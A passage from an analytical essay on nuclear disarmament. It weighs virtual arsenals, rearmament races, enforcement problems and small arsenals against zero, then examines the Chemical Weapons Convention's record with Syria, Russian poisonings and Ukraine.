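which is more than 480 only if q is above about 66 percent. If a monopoly is worth 10 a month, because its owner can dictate to everyone else, q has to be only about 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and they are probably too low, because a failed attack would leave the violator worse off than ordinary mutual rearmament. Still, a virtual arsenal deters breakout only if it is likely to survive an attack, and only if the violator cannot secure some other lasting gain during its monopoly.

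### Whether the capacity would survive

Ford thinks a virtual arsenal would be much harder to protect from attack than a real one. To eliminate a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy must find and destroy the submarine or the missile. If the submarine is mothballed and the warhead is in pieces, an enemy can interrupt redeployment at any of about seven points: reassembling the warhead, reactivating the missile, joining the two, loading the submarine, leaving port, reaching the patrol area, and the transport and communications that connect these steps.

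If each of the seven has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, the chance that all seven survive is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48 percent. The attacker's chance of success is therefore 52 percent, which is not enough if a monopoly is worth 5 a month but more than enough if it is worth 10.

If the deep burial that Drell and Jeanloz recommend raised each step's chance of survival to 97 percent, the whole chain would survive 81 percent of the time. With two unburied copies of everything, it would survive 93 percent of the time, as long as either copy of one step could work with either copy of the next. Duplication therefore helps more than burying a single copy of each step, though a government would presumably want both.

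The United States has been moving in the opposite direction, cutting its weapons complex from 15 sites in 1980 to 8 by 2005. Staff at the weapons laboratories told Ford that even a simple conventional attack on Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, would cripple the complex immediately. Building duplicate plants would be expensive, as would keeping idle ones in working order. After the cuts of 1991, the United States halved its rate of weapons production but hardly reduced the size or cost of its complex, because most of the costs were fixed.

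Mazarr shared Schelling's concern that inspection would help an attacker find its targets. He conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could resolve this. Hiding some plants would make them safer but also look exactly like cheating. Ford describes a possible vicious circle in which doubts about inspection lead states to make more elaborate preparations, which are harder to inspect and so create more doubt.

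States could reduce the problem by promising not to attack each other's plants, a promise India and Pakistan have kept since 1988. Such a promise is easy to make, but a state about to lose a war would have good reason to break it.

### Missile defenses that buy time

Missile defenses could also protect the plants. Schell thought a country that cheated would have only a small, untested force against large, fully tested defenses. The American strategist Keith Payne made a similar case. In 2007 the Bush administration also supported keeping defenses in a world without nuclear weapons, partly to buy time for other countries to respond. Perkovich and Acton add that advanced air forces could help stop a violator from delivering its first few bombs.

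Defenses would protect scattered plants much better than they would protect cities. Suppose a violator has five missiles and the defenses have an 80 percent chance of stopping each one. If it aims all five at cities, the chance that at least one gets through is 67 percent, enough to frighten any government. If it aims one at each of five plants, the chance that it destroys all five is only about 1 in 3,000. The target country might still give in to threats against its cities, but it would almost certainly keep some ability to rebuild.

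The violator could have defenses too. To be 95 percent sure of getting one weapon through the same defenses, its rival would need 14. If it finished another weapon every five days, the fourteenth would be ready 65 days after the first. Some analysts would therefore ban missile defenses in a disarmed world. Müller instead proposed keeping each country's defenses too small to stop the combined missiles of all the others. This might work against one isolated violator, but it requires other countries to rebuild weapons and pool them for someone else's benefit. A treaty can't easily allow defenses only to potential victims, since nobody knows in advance which countries will violate it.

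### Waltz's objections

Waltz thought the idea was confused. He argued that factories can't deter other factories from producing, because "only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence". He is right that a factory cannot retaliate on the day of an attack. But a violator that expects to lose its monopoly within weeks has less reason to seek one, even if nobody can punish it immediately. His objection is therefore strong only where the violator could achieve something lasting in those weeks.

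Waltz also gave the example of a "Hamburg grab". Cold War strategists worried that the Soviet Union would suddenly seize the West German city and then dare NATO to start a nuclear war to get it back. In a disarmed world, an aggressor could take some territory before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. Once armed, the victim would have to threaten nuclear war over territory it had already lost. Some of the laboratory staff Ford interviewed similarly worried that an aggressor might plan a war short enough to end before its victim could rebuild.

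Perkovich and Acton have a partial answer. They read the historical record as showing that nuclear weapons help a state resist attack but not hold conquered land, so an aggressor with a few bombs would still have to defend its gains against everyone else's conventional forces. Threatening nuclear war over a single city was not very believable in the Cold War either. But Waltz's scenario still shows that a virtual arsenal is a poor substitute for troops on the border. Rebuilding faster would give the aggressor less time to exploit its advantage, but it would also leave less time to negotiate in a crisis.

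Waltz was even more doubtful that a virtual arsenal could protect allies. The United States had trouble convincing them that it would use nuclear weapons on their behalf even when it had many thousands. Drell and Jeanloz disagree, and think a country unable to build weapons could rely on an ally that can. This is plausible in a slow crisis, but an ally close to a dangerous neighbor would probably feel safer if it could build its own weapons.

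### Would the winner of a race hold back?

Mazarr did not expect a race to rebuild to end in an attack. He thought it "highly unlikely" that states would adopt doctrines of launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts that doctrine would matter much if the leading state could still destroy its rival's capacity. He notes that many people who want to de-alert nuclear weapons do not trust stated doctrines today. They fear that a government expecting to lose its missiles would launch them on warning of an attack, whatever its official policy.

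Blair was optimistic for a different reason. He expected rearmament to happen in phases, with some forces gradually returning to readiness first. These forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would act as "ballast" and make the next phase calmer. He noted that the Soviet Union apparently raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing.

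Ford calls this an "astonishing concession" and asks why states should give up weapons on alert if they make a crisis more stable. Blair could answer that a few weapons help once a crisis has begun but are dangerous to keep on alert for decades. But the larger problem is that ballast is useful only when both sides have some, and at the start of a race one side may have the first three weapons and the other none. If inspectors also missed a state's first steps, as American intelligence apparently did, the result would be more like a successful breakout than like ballast.

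Blair himself worried that crews who had not recently fitted warheads to missiles would make mistakes and cause accidents, especially in a hurry. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew across the country carrying cruise missiles that nobody knew were nuclear-armed, and an Air Force investigation blamed a loss of attention to nuclear work since 1991. States could reduce this risk with regular exercises, but an exercise held during a crisis might set off a race to rearm.

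### Keepers of the arsenals, and imitators

Müller's objection is more political. He fears that the "arsenal-keepers", the officials and scientists who ran virtual arsenals, would have an interest in preventing the arsenals from ever being abolished, and that their work would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. He would accept virtual arsenals only as a stage on the way to a more genuine zero. His fear about the arsenal-keepers seems realistic, since Perkovich and Acton expect today's laboratories to lobby for that role.

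But a disarmed world would need some of these people. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had the international authority do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know of any new way to make them. Inspectors who have never designed a weapon may not recognize one in an unusual form. Putting the experts under an international body would address part of Müller's objection, although governments that wanted a hedge would probably insist on keeping some at home.

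The American defense analyst Brad Roberts worried that deliberate programs would spread. A country content with its incidental capacity might begin to prepare too if it saw its neighbors drilling to rebuild, and the "wildfire" of reactions to a single breakout would then spread faster. Schell had expected the nuclear balance at zero to be simpler than the Cold War's. But n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might have to watch each other, which is 36 pairs for nine former nuclear powers and 1,225 for 50 states. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each state would also have to consider what several others might do together.

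Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts who studied virtual arsenals, suggested allowing deliberate programs only to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. This would limit the number of programs, but India would be unlikely to accept a rule that allowed China a program but not India. Ford thinks that cost might limit the spread, since few states could afford duplicate, well-protected plants. But a state that cannot afford a capacity able to survive an attack may build a vulnerable one, which gives its enemies a reason to strike and the state itself a reason to rearm early.

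### Can all the conditions hold at once?

James Acton returned to the question in Carnegie Endowment's *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016). He observes that the scheme appeals to the same logic of self-help that critics normally use to argue against disarmament, and he looks for the conditions under which states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so first. The arguments above suggest five:

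1. Rivals can rebuild at about the same speed.
2. Each can still rebuild after an attack by conventional forces and a first few nuclear weapons.
3. Inspectors quickly notice a state that exceeds its permitted readiness, and can tell an exercise from the real thing.
4. Threatened governments respond in time.
5. No state wants nuclear weapons so much that it would accept its rivals having them too.

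Mazarr thought the first might be the most serious difficulty. Russia can probably make far more plutonium pits a year than the United States can, because it routinely rebuilds its warheads instead of storing them for decades. Legislatures and pressure groups might also delay rebuilding more in a democracy than in a dictatorship. A treaty could set a common rebuilding time, but governments would have a strong incentive to prepare secretly to rebuild faster. Kahn gave an example from conventional arms. The best turret for an American M-60 tank was a single casting, which only a few foundries could make, so a country preparing for a sudden expansion would do better with a slightly worse turret made in several pieces. Nuclear designers could make similar choices, and outsiders would have trouble telling a warhead designed for safe storage from one designed for quick assembly.

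The second condition conflicts with the third, as Mazarr recognized, and is too expensive for many states to meet. The fourth depends partly on nerve. The historian Philip Zelikow suggested that a violator might threaten a biological attack on any state that began to rebuild. The fifth depends much more on politics than on design, and would probably not hold for a state that feared a neighbor's stronger conventional forces.

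All five could plausibly hold among two or three large powers that were at peace, needed several months to rebuild, and had enough territory and money to scatter their plants. They are unlikely to hold among all nine of today's nuclear powers, and even less likely to hold among 50 states. The scheme is more convincing for the years just after disarmament, when governments would still be paying for it, than for the indefinite future.

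Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, suggests that the problem may disappear, because states that trusted each other enough to accept such a treaty would no longer need virtual arsenals. Mazarr, by contrast, thought that states could accept virtual arsenals without viewing one another very differently than they did just after the Cold War. Even if relations were good enough for a treaty, they might later worsen.

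Schell himself later put less weight on it. In *Reaching Zero* (The Nation, 2010), he still held that some deterrence would remain at zero, because a cheat's victims would also know how to build the bomb. But he did not want to propose "overelaborate schemes of nuclear rearmament", and thought the threatened countries' conventional forces would be enough. They might be enough against a small state, but it is much harder to see how they could force Russia or China to stop.

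## Enforcement, and whether small arsenals are safer than none

Schell's confidence that conventional forces could stop a violator assumes that governments would agree to use them. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in the January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". Arms controllers were focused at the time on detecting secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that a government may cheat even if it expects to be caught, provided it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. He had reached the same conclusion at RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

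Roberts (2001) points out in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that people often treat the question as rhetorical, but Iklé tried to answer it. He thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might soon drop them for the sake of other business with the violator. He also thought world opinion would not help much, because people forget. Military responses could either restore the balance that existed before the agreement or go further and punish the violator. Iklé thought restoring the balance would deter little, since a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment would deter more, but the injured country would have to pay for a larger defense and risk an arms race.

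This is a problem for virtual arsenals, because a country that rebuilds its weapons in response to a breakout only restores the balance. A violator that valued mutual disarmament would still be worse off, but one that had never liked the treaty might not be.

Suppose that a violator gains G if nobody responds and loses C if others do. Inspectors detect the violation with probability d, and governments respond to a detected violation with probability r. Cheating then pays if

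(1 − dr)G > drC

If the chance of detecting a violation (d) is 90 percent and the chance that governments respond to a detected violation (r) is 30 percent, the penalty (C) must be at least 2.7 times the gain (G) to deter the violator. Perfect detection would reduce this only to 2.3 times. But if d stayed at 90 percent and r rose to 90 percent, a penalty less than a quarter of the gain would be enough. In practice the two probabilities are linked, since governments are more likely to act on clear evidence than on a rumor.

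### Why governments may not respond

The disarmament of Germany after the First World War is the classic case of detection without enforcement. Article 205 of the Versailles treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Few disarmament plans since have proposed broader access. Germany evaded the treaty anyway, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and the inspectors left in early 1927.

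Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) write in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that Britain and France were by then tired of enforcing the treaty. They had disagreed about violations for most of the 1920s, and German governments exploited this. In the 1930s they agreed more often, but they agreed not to act. David Kay's warning about overlooked violations draws on this history.

By 1935 Germany no longer hid its rearmament. The League of Nations condemned it on April 17, and Hitler rejected the condemnation on May 21, as the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)* records. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's.

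Koch and colleagues compare Versailles with three later cases. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and eventually succeeded, helped by Gorbachev's rise to power. The dispute over Iraq's weapons ended only with the invasion of 2003, and North Korea kept its nuclear program. In three of the four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, all four cases began with a violation, so they provide little evidence of how often the fear of punishment prevents one. A nuclear breakout would also frighten other governments far more than an illegal radar did. But German rearmament was a mortal danger to France, and France still took no action on its own to stop it.

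Governments may also disagree about whether a violation has happened. Even Fetter and Oelrich accept that inspections are rarely conclusive and that a finding of noncompliance is a political judgment. Roberts writes that American accusations lost credibility after the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that Soviet forces and their partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He adds that allies sometimes find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Two years after he wrote, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that nobody ever found.

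Early detection makes this problem worse, because other governments would have the least proof when they had the most time to respond. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton give the example of inspectors who find that a state has secretly made polonium-210, which can help start a nuclear explosion, but find no sign of a program to make fissile material. The state could claim a peaceful purpose and say it had forgotten to declare the work.

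Some countries would also be in more danger than others. A few bombs could destroy Israel, and one or two could destroy London, but the United States would survive and could probably retaliate with conventional forces alone. Roberts found that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. So the most likely response to an ambiguous violation may be an attack by the one neighbor that feels directly threatened. Israel has launched such attacks several times.

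### Who would decide

Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, conclude that enforcement is harder and more important than verification. Even if inspections were perfect, other countries would still have to defeat a state that had decided to break the ban. Yet nuclear-armed governments fund research on verification and avoid assigning officials to study enforcement, perhaps because they are more comfortable with technical questions. Disarmament advocates have neglected enforcement too. The Canberra Commission, which the Australian government set up in 1995 to plan a world without nuclear weapons, wrote a report of about 120 pages that spent a sentence or two on enforcement, leaving it to the UN Security Council.

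The Security Council is the obvious body to enforce abolition, but any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself or a friend. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, argued that abolition would stall without reform of the veto. All five permanent members would have to agree to any reform, and India might demand a veto in return for giving up its weapons, since China has one.

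The abolition treaty could instead create a separate body in which nobody has a veto, while the five permanent members keep their Security Council vetoes on every other subject. But a nuclear violation would probably occur during a wider conflict, and Perkovich and Acton ask what would happen if the new body and the Security Council gave conflicting orders. The new body would also still need armies, and the largest ones belong to the countries most likely to have been outvoted.

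A second alternative is to make penalties automatic. BASIC (2018), a British-American think tank, has proposed binding Security Council resolutions with automatic enforcement. Perkovich and Acton consider a version in which a finding by inspectors would oblige every state, without a vote, to stop investing in the violator and selling it arms. They doubt that governments would agree. Domestic opponents could attack a treaty without automatic penalties as too weak, but they could also object that automatic penalties might punish their own country for a false accusation or a defensive precaution. If the violator were a major economy, its trading partners might fear retaliation. The inspectors' finding would also be the only step left to dispute, so the violator's friends would direct their pressure at it.

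North Korea left the NPT after inspectors had found it in violation. A treaty could forbid a state from withdrawing in those circumstances. It could also require a departing state to accept intrusive inspections first, and to keep any nuclear equipment it had bought from abroad under safeguards afterwards. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, has no withdrawal clause. Such rules would mainly remove the violator's legal excuse, which might help other governments agree on a response.

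None of these proposals deals with a violation by Russia, China or the United States. Schell and the Chinese scholar Pan Zhenqiang both criticized Perkovich and Acton for neglecting this case, and Perkovich and Acton accepted the criticism. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has replied to Schelling that a disarmed world would already have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. Such a response is credible against a small or isolated state, but against a great power it would mean a world war. Other governments would more probably respond by rebuilding their own nuclear weapons, which is the rearmament Schelling feared.

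### What ten hidden warheads would change

Enforcement matters less if other countries still have nuclear weapons. Kahn argued that the importance of a violation depends on how many weapons other countries have. Ten hidden warheads give a country little advantage over a rival with 500, but could give it a decisive advantage over a rival with none.

Suppose two rivals keep equal arsenals, with each warhead in a separate, known place. An attacking warhead destroys its target 80 percent of the time, so a target attacked by two has a 4 percent chance of surviving. To fire two warheads at every target, a rival that cheats needs a hidden stock as large as its declared one.

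| Declared warheads on each side | Hidden warheads needed | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 20 | Almost nil |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 13 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 66 percent |

Ten hidden warheads would be useless for disarming a rival with 500, but would give the cheat about a two-thirds chance of disarming a rival with ten. If every other state had disarmed, even one hidden warhead would give its owner a monopoly.

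Charles Glaser's 2008 paper on the instability of small numbers is about the lower rows of this table. As arsenals shrink, a given amount of cheating or rearmament matters more, and attacking the remaining forces becomes more tempting. Schelling cited the paper against zero, but it also counts against the small arsenals he preferred to zero.

Acton (2011) disagrees about small arsenals. In *Deterrence During Disarmament*, he concludes that the size of an arsenal has little bearing on most of the problems people associate with low numbers. He interviewed officials and experts in Russia and the United States, and examined the superpowers' early Cold War arsenals and the longer experience of China, France and the United Kingdom. He could be right, because the table assumes that the attacker knows where every warhead is. Britain keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times. If an enemy cannot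 find it, the few dozen warheads it can carry would survive an attack by 100 hidden warheads or by 1,000.

Acton's case depends on governments being content with small arsenals. China was his longest-running example outside Europe, but it has decided it wants a larger one, and has gone from about 240 warheads in 2011 to about 620. It may have several reasons, including a fear that American missile defenses could stop a small retaliatory strike.

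Acton was defending deep cuts, not abolition. If he is right, Schelling's position is stronger, because small arsenals would be a workable stopping point. If Glaser is right, states would pass through a dangerous stage on the way to zero, and again if abolition failed and they rearmed.

### Sixty-three years of quiet, and seventeen more

Small arsenals are safer than none only if deterrence keeps working. It could fail through accident or misjudgment even if no leader wanted a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He could not have reasoned that way if the United States had owned only a few missiles.

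Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, debated Waltz about abolition in *The National Interest* in 2010. Waltz held that nuclear weapons had kept the peace among the major powers for 65 years, because even a reckless leader can see the damage a nuclear war would do, and that removing them would make another world war possible. Sagan replied that the Cold War was a poor guide to a world with more nuclear states, some with unstable governments, and with terrorists who wanted a bomb. He worried less about leaders' calculations than about the organizations that guard and operate the weapons. The two arguments are partly about different dangers, so Waltz could be right about deliberate war between great powers and Sagan about accidents and theft. The choice would then depend on which danger was more likely.

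The historical record cannot settle how risky it is to keep nuclear weapons. Two rival states have had them since August 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war. A risk of 1 percent a year would still have left about a 46 percent chance of getting through those years, and even a risk of nearly 4 percent a year would have left a 5 percent chance. Yet if a risk of 1 percent a year continued, a nuclear war in the next century would be more likely than not. Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age* quotes Iklé making a related distinction between the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and the interpretation that deterrence is the reason.

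Schelling's "nuclear quiet" of 2009 has therefore lasted only in the narrow sense. Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones for four days, and that June Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type built to carry nuclear weapons. *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (Jaworek, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk of nuclear use "dangerously high". A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2025), at the Livermore laboratory, describes the international situation as "fragile and volatile". *Beyond Arms Control* (2026), from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, describes the treaties that have governed nuclear weapons since the late Cold War as breaking up.

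These events can support either side, since nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but no government involved used them. Either way, the fighting further weakens Schelling's sixth premise, that existing deterrence is calm by comparison.

Hostile states would still be rivals without nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) therefore call abolition "disarmed competition" and compare it with two options that keep nuclear deterrence. They argue that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number and type of weapons, and that many people in the debate assume the opposite. The term is useful because it does not imply that abolition requires friendship. It also makes Schelling's question harder to avoid, since competitors are the states most likely to race to rearm.

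### A break-even sum

Counting deaths instead of weapons gives a fuller version of the earlier comparison between a nuclear war that starts from zero and one between armed states. Let p be the yearly chance of a nuclear war and L the number of people it would kill. Zero causes no more expected deaths than an armed world as long as

p(zero) / p(armed) ≤ L(armed) / L(zero)

If a war that started from zero would kill one twentieth as many people, the break-even factor is again 20. Suppose a war between armed states would kill 200 million people and has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, an average of 1 million deaths a year. A war between rearming states that would kill 10 million would have to happen more than once every ten years, on average, to make zero the deadlier choice.

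But these figures compare zero with large arsenals. If a war between small arsenals would kill 20 million people, the break-even factor falls to 2. Cutting from large arsenals to small ones would then save an average of 900,000 lives a year, assuming the yearly risk stayed the same, while going on to zero would save at most another 100,000. Schelling complained in a 1985 essay that "Nobody ever offers a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers" (quoted in *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe*, Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2016). One such reason is that a war between smaller arsenals would kill fewer people. Perkovich raised the same point in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), asking how large an arsenal can be before its use would be too likely to cause a humanitarian and environmental disaster.

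The calculation leaves out conventional war, which matters most to defenders of deterrence. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people. If abolition raised the yearly chance of another such war by one percentage point, it would add an average of 600,000 deaths a year. Zero would then be safer than large arsenals only if the yearly risk of nuclear war at zero stayed below 4 percent, which is 8 times the armed world's risk instead of 20. An increase of one sixth of a percentage point would cancel the whole benefit of zero over small arsenals, even if nobody rebuilt a bomb. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, and the French analyst Bruno Tertrais hold that nuclear weapons prevent wars of this kind. Nobody can measure that effect to within a sixth of a percentage point, so the calculation cannot show that zero is safer than small, secure arsenals.

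It also treats 200 million deaths as exactly 20 times as bad as 10 million. A large nuclear war might cause worldwide famine or destroy societies beyond recovery, and anyone who gives extra weight to those outcomes should accept a much higher chance of smaller wars to avoid them. But a war that began in a world without nuclear weapons might not stay small, and it would end disarmament, leaving everyone exposed to the risks of nuclear arsenals again.

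The calculation above leaves out justice. Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?*, argue that most countries will not accept tighter controls on their own nuclear industries while a few states plan to keep nuclear weapons forever. Small arsenals might then lead to more nuclear states, and the risk of war would not stay at the assumed 0.5 percent. Zaluar suggests committing to zero but first reducing the world's total to a few hundred weapons with little role in daily politics, which he expects to take at least a decade. On the invented figures above, that reduction would bring most of the benefit of abolition before Schelling's argument had to be tested.

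## The chemical weapons ban as a test case

No attempt to abolish nuclear weapons has succeeded, but nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, which many could easily make again. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids its members to develop, make, keep or use them. It took effect in 1997 and had 193 members as of December 2025, according to SIPRI. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

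Eight members declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons (OPCW 2023). VOA reported that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The work took 26 years, and the United States finished 11 years after the last deadline the treaty allowed.

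This zero covers only the weapons that states declared. SpaceWar noted at the time that people suspected some states of keeping secret reserves.

### How the ban works

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A ban on a fixed list of chemicals would not have worked, because industry needs many of the chemicals that have served as weapons, and chemists can invent new ones. In the text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and this exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops a cylinder of it on a village. A laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but 5 tons would be inconsistent with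 that purpose. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* describes the definition as broad enough to cover "unknown and future" chemicals.

Inspectors cannot monitor every toxic chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine what members must report and which plants inspectors routinely visit.

| Schedule | What it covers | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
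| 1 | Weapons and their immediate ingredients, with few other uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | No state may hold more than 1 ton in total |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and inks | Plants must usually report amounts above 1 ton a year |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants must report output above 30 tons a year |

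Members declare each year what these plants have done and what they expect to do next, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks these declarations. Inspectors then visit a sample of the plants. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) gives plans for 200 industrial inspections in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so even at the 2027 rate inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they go more often to the riskiest plants. Sixty-two members still have no laws, or only partial ones, to carry out the treaty.

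The treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, and Fetter modelled his nuclear inspections on these. When one member demands a search of a site in another, the OPCW's governing council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. After they land, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site, where they can check vehicles coming out, and up to 108 hours to let them in. A government would thus have about two days to move a few dozen bombs unobserved.

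In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out. The reluctance is understandable, because a request is a public accusation, and each year without one makes the first look more hostile. Fetter wanted nuclear inspections to be frequent to avoid this problem.

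### What Syria hid

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The Syrian government denied responsibility, but it joined the CWC within weeks to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014 for destruction. It also declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors verified that all of them were permanently out of use.

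The inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they have raised 26 issues about it since 2014 and resolved only 7. Chemical attacks also continued. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* reports that OPCW investigators concluded Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine on a village in Hama in March 2017. In January 2026, the investigators also blamed the air force for a gas cylinder that injured 35 people at Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

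The United States responded by bombing Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, again in 2018. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did nothing, and the members suspended its voting rights in April 2021. Iklé had warned that a violator might simply endure this kind of reaction, and President Bashar al-Assad did so for years. Russia protected him in the Security Council, and he was fighting for survival in a civil war.

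Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. They now suspect more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and by May 2026 they had visited more than 20. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that Syria has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises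 Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. Former weapons experts had told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when the inspectors arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warn that more weapons may be buried or at risk of theft.

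Syria is therefore a partial success for verification. Inspectors knew within about a year that the declaration was incomplete, but it took them more than 12 years, and a change of regime, to find the weapons. Documents, interviews and free access helped them most, as they had in South Africa.

The amounts also matter. If each of the 42 bombs could hold 300 kilograms of nerve agent, together they would hold about 13 tons, or 1 percent of what Syria declared. That amount could kill a great many civilians, but it would not let Syria dictate terms to Israel or Turkey. By comparison, if Russia hid 1 percent of its weapons plutonium, it would have 110 significant quantities.

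### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Russia finished destroying its declared stock of about 40,000 tons in September 2017. Less than six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, someone used Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed, to poison Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who was responsible. Britain charged three Russian intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorized the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

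In 2020 German and OPCW laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. He recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The head of the OPCW replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

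Neither chemical was on the schedules when it was first used in an attack. The general purpose criterion had already made such use illegal, but routine inspections concentrate on the scheduled chemicals, so a state could make a new agent with little risk that an inspector would find it. Members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only after Salisbury. An assassination takes only a tiny amount of poison, however, so the poisonings are evidence that Russia kept the skill and some material, but not that it kept enough for a war. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because a few grams of plutonium are not enough for a bomb.

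The evidence from Ukraine is strongest for the mildest chemicals. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW tested grenades and soil from the front line three times, and each time two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS. The treaty lets police use CS but forbids it as a method of warfare. The head of the OPCW pointed out that inspectors do not regularly check members' stocks of such agents, so they cannot confirm that only the police have them.

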